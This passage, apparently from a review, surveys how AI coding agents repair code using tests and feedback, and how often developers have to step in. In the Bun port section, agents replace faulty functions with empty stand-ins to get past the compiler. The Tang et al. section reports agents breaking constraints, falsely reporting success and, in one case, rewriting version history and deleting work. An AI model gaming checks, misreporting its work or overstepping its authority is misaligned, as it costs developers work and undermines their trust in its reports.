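The simple rule predicts the opposite because it treats all attempts as independent. If p is 10% and r is 15%, it gives a failure rate of 7% for the tree with ten starts and only 3% for the tree with two. But ten repairs of one program tend to fail together if the program takes the wrong approach, while a new program may take another approach.

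In practice, chatbot users work on one program at a time, repairing it for a while before starting over. Olausson and colleagues also simulated this pattern, measuring model usage by the amount of text produced. Repair was somewhat less useful in this simulation, especially when first attempts already worked well.

Their trees don't include repairs of earlier repairs, so they can't show when further rounds stop being worthwhile. The ABAP fix rates and Zhang and Kothari's results suggest stopping after one or two rounds for weaker models and perhaps five to eight for those that keep improving. A repeated error is probably a better signal to stop than the round number. DeepSeek-R1's ten timeouts and ChatGPT's misplaced label both looked hopeless well before the limit.

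Starting over also has limits. Nogueira and colleagues had six models attempt 1,651 problems five times each. Counting a problem as solved if any of the five programs worked raised the success rate by no more than 10 to 12 percentage points over a single attempt. This was probably because the programs were too similar. The models also wrote better code after two rounds of feedback.

### Who explains the error

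Repair requires the model to find the fault and then correct it. To separate the two, Olausson and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the faults in GPT-3.5's programs while GPT-3.5 still wrote the code. On APPS, 4.7% of GPT-3.5's repairs worked with its own explanations and 11.5% with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 repaired its own programs, 10.8% of the repairs worked. GPT-3.5 could evidently make many repairs once GPT-4 had found the fault, although the two models' programs were different and may not have been equally hard to fix.

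They then tested whether people could explain failures better than GPT-4. Sixteen participants, 15 of them graduate students, each described in words what was wrong with five programs that GPT-4 had written. They saw the error message and two of GPT-4's own explanations, which they could use or ignore. Two participants reviewed each of the 40 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each human explanation and 25 for each of two of its own. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed all tests.

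| Difficulty | Programs | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28 | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 6 | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 6 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 40 | 33.3 | 52.6 |

The overall figures depend on which problems were chosen, and most were easy. Across all of APPS, where most problems are at interview level, GPT-4's repair rate was only 10.8%. People's advantage was relatively larger on the harder problems, but this is based on only three problems at each of the two harder levels.

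The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People were a little more likely to suggest a change of approach, and in seven cases they admitted to being unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 was not just copying a solution from them.

The success of a repair could depend heavily on a single explanation. For one introductory program, all 25 repairs passed with one person's explanation and none passed with the other's. The same happened with GPT-4's two explanations of that program. For 16 of the 40 programs, all 50 repairs based on GPT-4's explanations failed. People's explanations led to at least one working repair for seven of these 16 programs and none for the other nine.

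Participants were asked to spend about an hour on their five programs, or about 12 minutes per explanation, but their actual times weren't recorded. If GPT-4 writes one repair per explanation, a gain of 19 percentage points means about an hour of human work for each additional successful repair. Most of these problems were easy enough that a good programmer could have written the solution in less time.

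GPT-4 is an old model, but explanations of the cause also helped GPT-5 in RECODE-H. Most of those explanations came from an LLM that could see the correct code, and the few written by people helped less. It isn't clear that a person who hasn't seen the correct code would still help as much as people did in 2023.

### Recording what the program did

Some wrong explanations come from wrong guesses about what the code did when it ran. Programmers can avoid guessing by using a debugger to pause a program and look at its variables. Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, gave models similar information through a tool called LDB.

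LDB runs the failed program on a sample test and divides the run into blocks, which are stretches of code that execute without branching. It records the variables before and after each block. The model then receives the blocks with these values, judges whether each block does what the task requires, and uses its judgments to rewrite the program. If a long loop produces too many blocks to fit in the prompt, LDB includes only some of them.

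In one example, the program was supposed to check that a list was in ascending order and that no number appeared more than twice, but it rejected any list in which a number appeared twice. Given the recorded values, the model judged that the blocks checking the order were correct and found the fault in the last block, where `> 1` should have been `> 2`. An ordinary error message would have shown only that the function returned the wrong answer for the list it was given.

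The researchers compared LDB with models that explained their code line by line or worked out in text what each line would do, without values recorded from running it. GPT-3.5 solved 73.8% of the 164 HumanEval problems at first, 81.1% after explaining its own code and 82.9% with LDB. The last two figures differ by three problems. On two other benchmarks, LDB's advantage was 1.6 points.

The benefit was clearer in later rounds. Having GPT-3.5 explain its own code or start afresh stopped helping after two or three rounds, while LDB continued to add correct programs over ten. A plausible reason is that each run gives the model new facts, whereas explaining the same code again often repeats the same misunderstanding.

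Recording values after every block worked better than recording them after every line, perhaps because a single line often makes little sense alone. Recording them only for whole functions also worked less well than recording by block, and took about eight rounds per program. These methods all depend on a correct sample test to identify which result was wrong.

### Chip design without the engineer's messages

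In hardware design, such tools can replace a person's turns. In the 2023 Chip-Chat project, a human engineer ran the tests and passed the problems on to GPT-4. *SeqFeed* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) let agents run the simulator themselves on 256 design tasks, with up to 65 steps per task and no human messages.

Hardware errors are hard to trace because a circuit's signals change with every tick of its clock, and a wrong output may come from a mistake many ticks earlier. In one task, an agent designed a circuit to add up a stream of numbers, and the circuit returned 20 instead of 15 for the inputs 5 and 10. The simulator reported the mismatch but not its cause, and an agent that sees only the mismatch may try one theory after another. It could add print statements, but each new one means running the simulation again, which can take hours for a complex chip.

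The researchers gave the agents two tools. One searches a recording of all the signals for a particular moment, such as when the circuit accepted its last input. The other traces backward through the code to find which lines and earlier signals determined a value. In the example, the agent found that the running total was already 10 instead of 5 before the last number arrived. It then traced the total back to a condition that added a number whenever one was waiting, rather than when the circuit had accepted it.

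With simulator errors alone, the best of six model setups completed 60.4% of the tasks. Using the two tools together added 8.7 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the setup. In every setup, this was more than the sum of the gains from using each tool separately.

The tools also changed how quickly the agents' progress slowed. With error messages alone, DeepSeek Flash in its reasoning mode gained about 47 points in the first 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and only 7 in the next 679,000. With the tools, it gained 58 points at first and 13.5 afterward. Much of the slowdown in later rounds therefore came from the feedback, which repeated the same mismatch without new evidence about its cause.

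Querying signals with the tools also uses up part of the token budget, so at 10,000 tokens one model without reasoning did better with only error messages than with the tools. With only error messages, it stopped improving at 42%, while with the tools it reached 57%.

Even the most successful setup failed 29% of the tasks. People had also done a good deal of work before the agents started, since each task came with a specification and a set of tests.

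## Tests and sample inputs and outputs in place of the developer

The agents in the chip-design experiment needed no human messages because people had already written tests for every task. The tests served as an oracle, which is any source that determines the correct output. They showed when a result was wrong and when the program was finished, as a developer would in a conversation.

Using tests to choose among a model's programs can solve many more problems without changing the model. For about a third of the problems in the 2021 Codex experiments, running the tests on the model's 100 attempts identified a working program, but choosing by the model's own probabilities did not.

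### How far to trust a pass

Suppose that each attempt at a task is right with probability 0.2, wrong but passes the tests with probability 0.1, and fails them with probability 0.7. The loop stops at the first program that passes. A failure only leads to another attempt, so the program it stops at is right with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3

Without a limit on attempts, the loop takes 3.3 attempts on average (1/0.3) and delivers a wrong program one time in three. With a limit of five attempts, it ends with a right program 55% of the time, a wrong one 28% of the time, and nothing 17% of the time. The developer knows immediately when the loop produces nothing, but may not discover that a program is wrong for weeks.

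More generally, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, s the share of right programs that pass, and f the share of wrong programs that pass. Then

share of accepted programs that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

In the example, s is 100% and f is 12.5% (0.1 out of 0.8). The table keeps p at 0.2 and varies the tests.

| Tests | Right programs that pass (s) | Wrong programs that pass (f) | Accepted programs that are right | Average attempts |
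|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Weak | 100% | 50% | 33% | 1.7 |
| As in the example | 100% | 12.5% | 67% | 3.3 |
| Strong | 100% | 2.5% | 91% | 4.5 |
| As in the example, but too strict | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 5.0 |

The loop needs more attempts to pass stronger tests, but those attempts cost much less than a developer's time. Tests that reject half of the correct programs waste attempts and also make a pass less reliable, because wrong programs make up a larger share of those that pass.

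The same tests are more trustworthy when the model is better. With the tests from the example, a model that writes a correct program 60% of the time would deliver a correct one 92% of the time.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose that on half of the tasks, 40% of the model's attempts are correct and 5% are wrong but pass the tests, while on the other half, none are correct and 15% are wrong but pass. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, and a program that passes on the first attempt is still correct two times in three. But by the fifth attempt, most of the easy tasks already have a passing program, and a program that passes then is correct only 31% of the time. So the more attempts a program took to pass, the more carefully a developer should check it.

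### Tests that come with the request

Sample tests take the developer very little effort, since many requests already contain an example. Even a few can improve results, as they did for GPT-4 on the olympiad problems.

Public tests are weak protection against wrong programs, though. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving the quality of generated code on four models. One was a loop that sent the model warnings from a static analyzer, a tool that checks for style problems and likely faults without running the code. The loop also used public tests, which were supposed to stop it from breaking anything. On HumanEval+, which has hundreds of hidden tests per problem, the loop still lowered the share of problems solved by up to 9.94 points from the model's first attempt. Some revisions must have broken behavior that the public tests didn't cover.

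Generating more programs to choose from also lowered correctness on hidden tests for both versions of Google's Gemma model in Kadam's experiment. Kadam kept the program with the best rank, which depended partly on the analyzer's findings.

These losses may not carry over to new problems. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than chance could explain. Kadam thinks the models probably saw HumanEval+ problems in training. If so, their first answers may come partly from memory, and revising them may make them worse.

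### Tests the model writes

When neither the request nor the project contains tests, the model can write its own. But if it takes the length of a booking to mean nights when the developer meant days, its test will contain the same mistake and the program will pass. Such tests can catch only errors in implementing the model's interpretation, such as a crash or a wrong index.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, showed that faulty code also makes a model's tests worse. They asked 11 LLMs to write tests for 470 short Python problems, giving them the task description together with either a correct or an incorrect program. They counted a test as accurate if the correct program passed it, and then checked how many buggy programs the tests caught. On the HumanEval problems, the results were:

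| Program shown to the model | Accurate tests | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Incorrect | 57.1% | 75.0% |

A correct program fails an inaccurate test. If a model writes five tests, each with an independent 57.1% chance of being accurate, a correct program passes all five only 6% of the time. With an 80.4% chance, it passes all five 34% of the time. Inaccurate tests probably cluster on hard problems, so the real pass rates would be higher, but a loop that requires code to pass every model-written test could easily reject correct programs.

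Tests caught a much smaller share of 41 bugs from real projects, 13.5% when the models had seen the correct code and 7.1% when they had seen the buggy code. The models are old, and current ones would surely do better, but the reason for the drop doesn't depend much on their age. A model that infers the expected output from buggy code will treat the bug as intended behavior.

Adding a written description of the task improved bug detection by 34%, so it is better to have the model write tests from the request than from the finished code. Huang and colleagues also found that models were less easily misled by their own incorrect code than by other incorrect code. This is a slight advantage for agents that test their own code, but it doesn't help if the agent has misread the request.

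Some bad tests are easy to catch automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, that also grades the tests an agent submits. The tests must fail on the original code, before the agent's fix. This rules out tests that pass whatever the program does, but not tests based on a misreading, because a test that expects 2 for the booking also fails when the function doesn't exist yet.

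### Tests the user approves

A user can correct such a test without reading any code. The owner of the car rental company would see immediately that it should expect 3.

TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues presented in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), uses tests in a loop to clarify the user's intent. The model writes several candidate programs and several candidate tests. The user says whether a test matches what they want, and TiCoder discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer. It favors tests on which the candidates give different results, since other tests can't distinguish between them.

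If every test split the remaining candidates in half, five yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one program out of 32. Real tests rarely split them evenly, and the right program may not be among the candidates.

In a study with 15 programmers, those who used this workflow were significantly better at judging whether AI-written code worked, and they reported less mental effort. The researchers also simulated the workflow with four LLMs on two sets of Python problems. Within five answers, the share of problems for which the first suggestion was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points. An idealized stand-in for the user gave the answers, so the gain is close to the most a person could achieve.

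Approval works best when the user can work out the right output in their head. This is easy for a booking but hard for a tax calculation or a weather model, where a wrong number can look plausible.

### A C compiler with GCC as the reference

The strongest oracles are usually ones that people built for another purpose, such as an old program that already does the job. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have plenty of these. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in February 2026. Carlini put each agent in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of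 the operating system.

At first the agents worked from existing test suites for C compilers. Each agent picked a different failing test, so they rarely got in each other's way. The kernel was harder because it is one huge program that either worked or didn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. If one file in 1,000 were faulty, halving the set each time would find it in about ten builds. This let different agents work on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another technique.

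Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the agents' surroundings. That included:

- finding good test suites and writing build scripts for open-source programs to compile;
- watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests to catch them;
- adding automatic checks late in the project, when new features had begun to break old ones;
- keeping test output short, and offering a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours running them;
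- giving some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code.

Carlini also chose the goal and some of the design. He intervened a lot, but very little of that involved correcting code in the usual sense.

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites, including one that GCC's developers use to stress their own compiler, but it is still not a replacement for GCC. Its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimization switched off. It also has to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

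Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the programming language Swift, reviewed the code. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation.

### Porting Bun with its own test suite

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all of it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the port, which took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

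The oracle was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. On one of the systems tested, it made almost 1.4 million checks in about 60,000 tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

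Before that, the agents had to get the code to compile, with the Rust compiler as the oracle. It reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents dealt with them by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins that would compile. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

The reviewers were also copies of Claude. Two of them checked each change, seeing only the change and not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. This makes a reviewer less likely to repeat the writer's misreading, though both are still the same model. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code that compiled without errors would free a piece of memory twice.

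Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output for problems and usually had Claude correct the instructions that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. Before merging, Sumner also read much of the code alongside the Zig original, checked that the tests were really running, and tried commands locally.

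The port passed every test, yet Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, a check that the program's assumptions hold. Zig runs that function in every build, but Rust removes the equivalent check from the released version, along with the function call, so the program worked for developers and failed for users. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that large projects reached.

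Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size. But the suite hadn't prevented bugs in the old version either, and the new release fixes 128 that occur in the last Zig version. A translation that copied such bugs would also have passed, and this one did copy an off-by-one error from the Zig code. After the merge, the team added automatic tools that feed random input to Bun's parsers around the clock. These tools have led to about 15 more fixes, which Claude proposes and people review.

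Both accounts come from Anthropic employees, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and neither includes a count of interventions. The projects are also unusual, because few developers already have a million checks for the program they want, and most new features have no older version to compare with.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Tests are less thorough in ordinary project work. In March 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied what happens when a project's maintainers review code that has passed its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts an issue as solved if the changed code passes the project's unit tests.

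Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore expresses each model's merge rate as a share of that 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%.

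Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some over style or project conventions, and others because the code broke something else or didn't solve the issue, which the tests had missed. In the formula, a pass was therefore right about half the time, if "right" means "ready to merge".

The agents were models from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they couldn't revise their work after the review, as human contributors normally can. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompts or feedback might resolve many of the problems. Still, if the agents had worked in a loop that stopped when the tests passed, the developer would have had more feedback to give about half of the time.

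In the study, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But they were also told to ignore missing tests, which made things easier for the agents.

Ordinary tests also miss security flaws. Kadam tested current models on SusVibes, a benchmark that checks whether code is secure as well as whether it works. The leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks. A user trying out the program would not notice the flaw, and a loop that stops when the functional tests pass would leave it in place.

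### FrontierCode and unstated requirements

Cognition designed its benchmark so that the grading reflects maintainers' judgment. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading uses tests, rules about which files a change may touch, and an LLM that checks the code against the maintainer's criteria. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

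In one task in the first version, the agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could detect the difference. The maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. The agent's program was functionally correct by the definition used here, but it would still have needed a correction.

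Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version in June, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, draws on more projects, has 43% more blockers, and asks for larger changes. It also puts more weight on requirements that the request doesn't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in similar code nearby. The table gives percentage scores for some of the models Cognition ran on both versions.

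| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The top two models lost about ten points, and the others lost between 19 and 27. The harder version may separate models by how well they infer what the user didn't say, but its tasks are also bigger, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

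Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the newer version, which differs from a merge rate because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. At least 45% of the model's solutions therefore cleared every blocker, and perhaps quite a few more did. Each of the others would need at least one correction from a maintainer, or a more detailed request.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, and it has a commercial interest in showing that other benchmarks fall short. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

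### Tests that reject correct programs

During the Bun port, one test gave the program a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of memory for nested calls at that depth. The Rust version needed less of that memory, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. An agent told to make every test pass could have added an artificial limit to bring the error back, so someone had to recognize that the test was out of date.

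Tests written for one particular solution often reject other working solutions. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, tells the model not to modify the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model might otherwise rename a function, update the tests to match, and fail because the grading tests still use the old name. Epoch estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks have errors.

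By September 2026 the best system had reached 97% on that benchmark, according to Kadam. That score is suspiciously high if 5% or more of the tasks are faulty, and it fits the reason OpenAI gave for dropping the benchmark in February, that models had increasingly seen it in training. OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well.

The audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Coding agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision on each, while five experienced engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

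Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, and some requests left out or contradicted what the tests required. Both faults cause good programs to fail. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so agents may be worse at noticing what a test suite leaves out.

Models had still reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must pass many of the broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. For the rest, the models may have guessed the unstated details or memorized the original fix, though memorization is much less likely to help in a developer's own project.

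METR's maintainers found fewer false failures. They looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and thought the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. People had also screened that benchmark for unfair tests beforehand.

FrontierCode uses an LLM to adapt the tests to the names and error messages the agent chose, so that different valid solutions can pass. This removes some false failures, but the LLM can make mistakes, and an adapted test might accept an incorrect solution.

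In a developer's own repair loop, an overly strict test can use up every round on a program that was right from the start. More feedback from the same test won't help, so the developer has to correct the test or add the missing detail to the request.

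## How often developers step in when agents test their own code

A coding agent can run a project's tests, write new ones and fix its own failures before the developer sees anything. The developer should then only have to make corrections that no test could supply. Several studies of real sessions have looked at how often developers still need to correct the agent, and their estimates differ widely. One found that open-source developers object to the agent's work or interrupt it in about half of their turns, while another found a clear breakdown about once in twenty turns.

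These studies show how often people step in when agents can test their code, but not how many interventions the testing prevented, because they don't compare sessions in which the agent ran tests with sessions in which it didn't.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025 while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each one succeeded. But the average covers sessions of every difficulty, so the hardest tasks may still have needed as much help as before. Anthropic also doesn't give the success rates, so the doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

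The staff may also have turned off Claude Code's default request for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions by Claude in each. Approving every action in such a session would take up to 40 clicks, while a user who approves everything in advance and interrupts 9% of turns would step in about once every three sessions. If the staff figure includes approvals, it could have fallen a long way without any improvement in the model.

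Users generally let Claude run without any approvals more often as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions do so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems right, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who found the tool frustrating may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, in which case beginners and experienced users differ in more than experience.

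Most turns are too short for much supervision, with a median length of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% last more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025.

### What users decide, and how much their knowledge matters

For the larger study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Much of what users contribute is therefore planning rather than correction, and test results can't replace it.

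Claude also rated how well each user seemed to know the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert on a reconciliation script if they know exactly which rules it must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

| | Novice | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
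| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

"Verified" means the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The success and abandonment rates compare users doing the same kind of work, of about the same estimated value, in the same month.

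Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be enough. Having a software-related job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people with such jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

Part of the gap between novices and experts may come from the way Anthropic measured it. The expertise rating depends partly on what the user asks Claude to verify and on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. Someone who asks for tests gets a higher rating and also leaves more evidence of success in the transcript. The 19% of novices who gave up are harder to explain this way, since a session can be counted as abandoned without that kind of evidence.

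The share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing something broken fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. This category describes the purpose of a session, not how often the user corrected Claude. For example, it includes a session spent repairing a ten-year-old bug but not one in which the user corrects Claude five times while building something new. The share may have fallen only because people found other uses for the tool, such as running software and analyzing data, both of which grew.

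### Objections in half of all turns

The September 2026 version of the SWE-chat collection contains 229,000 prompts from more than 700 projects. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. Baumann and colleagues found almost the same rates whether the agent had written all of the committed code or none of it. The rates also stayed fairly stable from January to September, although stronger models came out. Users may have given better agents harder work, or many of their objections may concern taste, which a more capable model can't predict either.

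The figure is approximate because a small LLM, Qwen 3.5 9B, labeled the messages. In a test on 100 messages that people had already labeled, it correctly judged whether a message was pushback 79 times. The true rate of pushback would be about 25% if all 21 errors were false alarms and about 67% if all were misses. The errors almost certainly include both, so a rate near half is plausible.

Pushback also includes cases where the agent made no mistake. Under the instructions to the LLM, a mid-task change of direction, such as "actually, let's do X instead", is a correction. A developer who sees a working page and decides it needs a different layout therefore counts as pushing back, even though the agent did what the developer had asked.

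The share of agents' code that gets committed is another measure of this friction. Baumann and colleagues could match just under half of the sessions to particular commits, and in those sessions 59.4% of the lines that agents produced ended up in a commit. Agents rewrote about 8% themselves, and developers deleted most of the rest. In a sample of 100 deletions, 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form. A deletion doesn't always mean the developer was dissatisfied, since some of the lines may have been experiments that nobody meant to keep.

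### What developers object to

Baumann and colleagues don't publish separate rates for corrections, rejections and failure reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what goes wrong, with an analysis of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Just over a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat's first release, and the rest from developers who published their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory.

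An LLM read each session, extracted episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant, and had to support each one with direct quotations. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates, often because the LLM had flagged something that the developer hadn't complained about. People checked 200 of the remaining episodes and found that 93% were genuine. One episode can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

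| What went wrong | All episodes | In code editors | In command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Reported its own work wrongly | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

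The constraints that agents break are often simple. One developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Requests that agents misread usually left out a detail. One developer who wanted numbered pages asked only for pagination, and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The program may have worked correctly in all of these cases.

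Probably between a fifth and two fifths of developers' visible complaints concern code that doesn't work. Episodes labelled as faulty code make up 18% of the total, but that is too low, because developers often discover an agent's false claim of success when they try the program and it fails. Adding every episode with a false report gives 40%, which is too high, because the two labels often overlap and some false reports concern other things, such as whether an upload finished. At least half of the complaints, then, probably concern code that ran but wasn't what the developer wanted, or the way the agent worked.

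Developers complain about faulty code much less often in command-line tools than in editors. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per turn in command-line tools and 0.132 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly one complaint about faulty code in 230 command-line turns and one in 33 editor turns. Command-line agents can run what they write, which would explain part of the difference. But the command-line sessions are also more recent and use different agents for different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of testing.

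The number of episodes per turn fell over time. Faulty code made up a smaller share of the remaining episodes, and broken constraints and false reports made up a larger share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, but that it is harder to reward an agent for respecting a constraint or reporting honestly. This is plausible, though the data would look similar if developers had started to state more constraints.

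In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent went beyond its authority. In one, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work.

### Agents that correct themselves leave no trace

Tang and colleagues could tell how 9% of the episodes ended. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The method can't show that agents hardly ever notice their own mistakes, though the numbers could be read that way.

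The data include an episode only if the developer pushed back. If an agent breaks a test, reads the failure and repairs the code within one turn, the developer sees a working program and says nothing, so no episode is recorded. The 3% therefore excludes errors that agents fix this way. It also excludes errors that nobody noticed and problems that developers fixed by hand without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues think such silent fixes are common for small coding errors in editors.

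Agents do sometimes correct themselves when the environment exposes a mistake. The agent corrected itself in about a fifth of the episodes that involved a faulty command and had a visible ending.

### Why the counts differ

The rates below all describe people working with coding agents in 2025 and 2026, but the groups of people and the definitions of stepping in differ.

| Source | Whose sessions | What it counts | Rate |
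|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff, December 2025 | Interventions, undefined | 3.3 per session |
| Anthropic | Users of Claude Code | Interruptions | 5% to 9% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who publish their sessions | Interruptions | 4.5% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | The same developers | Pushback after a turn | 45.7% of turns |
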